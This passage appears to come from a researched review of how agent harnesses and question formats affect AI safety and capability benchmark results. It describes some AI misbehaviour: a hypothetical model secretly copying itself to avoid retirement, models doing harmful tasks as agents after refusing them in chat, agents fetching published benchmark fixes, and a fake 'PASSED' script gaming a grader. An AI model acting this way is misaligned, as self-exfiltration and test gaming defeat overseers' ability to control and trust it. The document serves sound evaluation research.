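A separate experiment compared direct calls with a harness while holding the question format constant. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, both directly and through a harness that gave the full question to three calls and used a fourth to combine their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, the models got 772 of 1,100 answers right with each method. On the open-ended questions, they got 843 right directly and 837 through the harness.

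Changing the format made a much bigger difference. Open-ended versions scored about 5 points higher on bias and 20 points higher on sycophancy. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so some of that gap may come from the grading.

The small averages also hide large effects on particular models and questions. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points. On the bias test, the critic in the multi-agent arrangement raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage did not contain the answer and the model should have said so, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage did contain the answer. That drop would make the system much less useful for answering questions, though someone who cared only about avoiding biased guesses might accept it.

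### Whether answers predict actions

Even if a harness barely changes a model's answers to safety questions, those answers may be a poor guide to what an agent will do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that answering questions and acting as an agent are too different for one to predict the other.

One of their examples is a yes-or-no question that tells a model it will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. The question states the important facts, whereas a real agent might learn of its retirement from one email among lunch plans, office chat and a fire-safety policy. Nobody would ask it whether to copy itself. It would have to notice the opportunity and carry out a series of commands, each of which might look harmless.

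The agent therefore receives different inputs and can take different actions. It also responds to the results of earlier steps, and the harness can change how it reasons by adding memory or prompting it to plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that using a questionnaire to judge an agent requires assuming that none of these differences matters much.

Their most direct evidence comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models often carry out harmful requests as agents after refusing them in conversation. Their other evidence is less relevant. For example, they note that tools greatly improve a model's accuracy on some questions, which shows that agents can do more than bare models, but not that they are less inclined to behave safely. The two authors call their case preliminary.

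Gringras's results do not contradict this argument. Gringras put a harness around the model but still asked it questions, so most of the differences that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe were absent. The results show that some harnesses barely change the answers to a questionnaire, but they do not show that those answers predict actions.

A questionnaire could still be useful if the models with the safest answers also made the safest agents, even if every model behaved worse as an agent. But the ranking can change with the question format. On Gringras's sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 did best with multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 did best with open-ended answers.

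A better test would give the same models both the questions and the corresponding jobs, in several harnesses. The jobs are needed because a model that can recite the refund policy may still enter the wrong figure. In the τ-bench results, the most common rule violation that Rabanser and colleagues found was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

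## What benchmark scores can say about the harness

A developer can seldom determine from a public leaderboard which harness is best. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrected version of a popular coding benchmark, on which Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%. Opus ran in Claude Code and Astra ran in Codex, so the gap could come from the models, the harnesses or how well each model suits its harness. Separating these explanations requires running the same models in several harnesses.

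### Few like-for-like comparisons

Such comparisons used to be rare. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) searched for earlier results from nine models on nine agent benchmarks. Only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness. GAIA's leaderboard had more than 20 entries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly all in different harnesses, some with no public description.

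Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to fill this gap. They ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, mostly in harnesses designed for each benchmark. On some benchmarks they also tested a generalist harness with general-purpose tools. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

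At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks in the specialised harness and 2% in the generalist one. But on CORE-Bench it did better in the generalist harness, with 36% against 27%. The 2% is therefore probably due to some incompatibility between that model, that harness and those tasks, and is weak evidence of how much structure an agent needs. Most combinations ran only once because repeats would have cost too much, so the smaller gaps between harnesses could be chance.

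HAL also compares a harness with something close to a bare model on SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems. In one arm, models received only a prompt to solve each problem. In the other, they also had tools such as a Python interpreter and a Wikipedia search. Nine models or model settings appear in both arms. Together they succeeded in 22 of 585 attempts by direct prompting, for $29, and in 19 with the tools, for $804. The average cost per solved problem was about $1.30 without the harness and $42 with it.

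Those models date from 2025 and failed almost every problem, so the totals are weak evidence about accuracy. Models also differed in whether they did better with tools. At its low reasoning setting, o4-mini solved six problems directly and three with tools, while o3 solved three directly and six with tools. The difference in cost is much clearer.

### How much of the outcome the harness explains

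Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, counting one attempt per task for each combination. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

They then calculated how much of the variance in outcomes (whether each attempt succeeded or failed) came from each source.

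| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Harness | 0.29% |
| Particular pairings of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Remainder | 65.0% |

Dan and colleagues describe the remainder as variation between runs of a task. But with one attempt per combination, it also includes any tendency of a model or harness to do well on particular tasks.

The harness's 0.29% share of the variance corresponds to a gap of three percentage points between the highest and lowest average success rates. The three harnesses averaged 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2% over the three models, and the variance of those averages is 0.00016. Each outcome is 1 or 0, so if a share p of attempts succeeds, the total variance is p(1 − p). Here p is about 0.94, which gives 0.057, so the variance between harnesses is about 0.3% of the total.

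Differences that matter to users can also explain only a small share of the variance. If one harness solved 97.5% of tasks with every model and another solved 90%, the second would fail four times as often, but the choice between them would explain only 2.4% of the variance. Similarly, the choice of model explained less than 3%, even though Inkling's average was 8.5 points below Kimi K3's.

Averaging over models also hides effects on particular pairings of model and harness. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the best and worst harnesses were less than two points apart. But Inkling's solve rate was 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode (95% interval 4.7 to 10.2), and it failed nearly twice as many tasks in Pi. That gap matters to someone using Inkling, even though it barely shows up in the breakdown.

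The 0.29% figure also depends on which harnesses the researchers chose. All three let a single model read files, edit them and run commands in a loop. Pi and OpenCode have separate tools for reading and editing, while mini-SWE-agent has only a command line. The study tested neither a bare model nor a team of agents. A bare model without access to the code would solve almost nothing. If the study had included a fourth arm that solved nothing, the choice of arm would have explained about 79% of the variance. The 0.29% therefore applies to a choice among similar coding harnesses and does not show how much a harness adds to a bare model.

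Even among these three, the choice of harness could affect how many tokens a model used per solved task. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every harness.

### Ranking pairs and ranking models

A leaderboard can rank pairs of models and harnesses accurately and still be a poor guide to which model is better, because the answer can depend on the harness. In HAL's results on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web-navigation tasks, GPT-5 scored 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% with SeeAct, a harness that works from screenshots. With another harness, Browser-Use, Sonnet scored 38% and GPT-5 scored 32%.

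In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable rankings are on HAL's nine benchmarks. Their reliability coefficient is the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between what is being ranked. It is near 1 if the ranking would hold under new conditions and near 0 if the ranking is mostly noise. The coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model-harness pairs on new tasks of the same kind, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone, which should also hold in other harnesses.

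More tasks would not close this gap. In simplified form, the reliability of a model ranking is

M / (M + H/h + T/t).

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, and H is the variance from some models suiting some harnesses better than others. T is the noise that depends on the tasks, and h and t are the numbers of harnesses and tasks. (In the full formula, more harnesses also reduce some of the task noise.)

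For example, if M and H are both 1 and T is 10, two harnesses and 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.59. Ten times as many tasks would raise it to 0.66, but adding more could never raise it past 0.67 because H/h stays the same. Eight harnesses with the original 50 tasks would give 0.75. In HAL's data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

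Testing on a variety of benchmarks also helps if the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Harnesses also appear to matter more in HAL's data than in SWE-Bench Pro V2. When Hardy and colleagues pooled HAL's benchmarks, they could not tell whether models or harnesses accounted for more of the variation, but they estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the harness than on the model. Liu and Han found no set of tasks on which any of the coding products they tested reliably did best. The results probably differ because HAL compares specialised harnesses with a generalist one, and some pairings of model and harness barely worked.

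These estimates are imprecise because no HAL benchmark has more than three harnesses. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models, and for Online Mind2Web the estimate was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). The high reliability figures for pairs partly reflect the wide spread of scores among HAL's entries, and they would be lower for products whose true scores differ by only a point or two. Reliability here describes the ranking, so a high value does not mean that any of the ranked agents behaves consistently.

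### Scores that measure something else

Differences in scores can look like harness effects when they come from a poor connection to the test or from chance variation between reruns. Other faults are harder to detect from the scores.

A harness may do the work that the benchmark is meant to test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, which simulates an unreliable trade-data service. An agent has to fetch every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records. In the original harness, ordinary code did all of this and the model only filled in a template. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no model scored 96.8.

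The scoring program also checked the form of a submission without comparing its records with the true ones. Invented records with consistent supporting information scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct records.

Zhang and colleagues then gave seven models a task with duplicate records, both in the original harness and in one that left every decision to the model. They ran each model five times in each harness and compared the submissions with the true records. In the original harness, all seven models submitted identical, correct files. When the models made the decisions, four still scored 1.0, but GPT-4o scored 0.4 and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. GPT-4o-mini never submitted anything, so its score reflects a failure to finish more than poor handling of duplicates.

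The original benchmark was nearly useless for testing models. The harness produced an impressive result, taking Llama from complete failure to a perfect score on this task. But the script did almost as well as the leading models on the original benchmark, which suggests that the reliability came from ordinary code and that the model could have been left out.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench, whose scoring they found sound. Switching between them changed one model's score by up to 27 points. But each score came from only 15 tasks, so the largest change amounts to four tasks and could be due to chance.

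An agent with internet access can also look up the answer, because the finished repairs for SWE-bench tasks are on GitHub. In early runs by Liu and Han, before they blocked the internet, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, those that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, and those that never used the network passed 71%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the fix may not account for the whole gap. But a harness that made browsing easier could have raised scores without making the model better at fixing bugs.

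Liu and Han discarded those results and enforced the ban through the network settings instead of the prompt. This change could have unfairly left OpenCode without its search tools, because OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it needs it, so they installed the program in advance.

A harness can also contain answers to the test. τ-bench's official few-shot harness shows the model worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after spending about $1,000 testing the harness, and they excluded the results. They found the problem by using a language model to search the transcripts, and could not have found it from the final scores alone.

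A mismatch between the agent's software and the grader's can turn a good attempt into a failure. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 harness study, the grader used one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while Pi and OpenCode gave agents another. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy, and the grader then crashed and the attempt counted as a failure. None of these failures occurred in mini-SWE-agent.

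Thirteen failures out of 5,778 attempts hardly affect the overall results, but they could matter for a close comparison. Kimi K3 had five of them in Pi and two in OpenCode. If all seven had passed, OpenCode's lead over Pi with that model would shrink from 1.7 points to about 1.2.

A mismatch can also raise costs without causing a failure. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) examined Kimi K3 in five harnesses, several of which started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment. The agents ran into import errors and kept retrying.

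### How to design a fair test

A test of whether a harness makes a model more reliable needs at least four arms. The table shows what each comparison would measure.

| Arm | What the model receives | Effect measured against the previous arm |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | One call with all the material in the prompt | |
| Repeated bare calls | Several independent calls, with a vote or check to choose an answer | Extra compute |
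| Minimal harness | A loop with tools | Acting and reading the results |
| Full harness | The same tools, plus plans, checkers or other agents | Orchestration |

The last three arms should have the same budget. A minimal harness usually uses less of it per attempt, so it should get more attempts. Every arm should use the same method to choose among attempts.

The bare-model arm is the hardest to set up fairly. A model that cannot open files needs the relevant ones in its prompt, but a researcher who uses the known fix to select them reveals where the bug is. It is simpler to use tasks whose material fits in one prompt, such as a small program, a contract or a set of financial statements. For tasks that require actions, such as booking a flight, the minimal harness has to be the baseline.

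The minimal and full harnesses should have access to the same files, websites, databases and programs. Otherwise an apparent gain from orchestration could come from a better search tool, as in Starace's comparison of planning harnesses with ReAct. If the answers are online, researchers should block network access and install anything a harness normally downloads beforehand. They should also grade the work in a fresh copy of the environment. Dan and colleagues used a script that replaced Python with a program that printed "PASSED", and it received full marks when the grader ran in the same environment as the script.

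Two simple checks would catch several of these faults before the main experiment. Dan and colleagues confirmed that their grader accepted the known solution to every task and rejected an empty one. A second check, suggested by the script in ComtradeBench, is to run the harness with simple rules in place of the model. If the score hardly falls, the tasks cannot measure the harness's effect on a model.

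The test should include several models of different strengths, preferably from more than one company, with separate results for each. It should also repeat every combination unchanged. Five runs per task would be enough to estimate the average success rate, the flip rate between identical runs, and pass^k for small k.

Such a test would cost roughly $50,000. Four arms, three models, 450 tasks and five runs come to 27,000 attempts, at HAL's average of about $1.84 each. A company with one job to automate would spend far less by using its own tasks and only the one or two models it is considering.

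Results should include the cost per solved task, counting the money spent on failures. This figure can favour a system that solves only easy tasks, so the cost of the additional successes matters too. Suppose a minimal harness solves 50 of 100 tasks for $50 and a full harness solves 80 for $120. The averages are $1.00 and $1.50 per solved task, but the 30 extra successes cost $70, or $2.33 each. Results should also include the number of wrong answers the system presented as finished, because finding and undoing one may cost a user more than the run that produced it.
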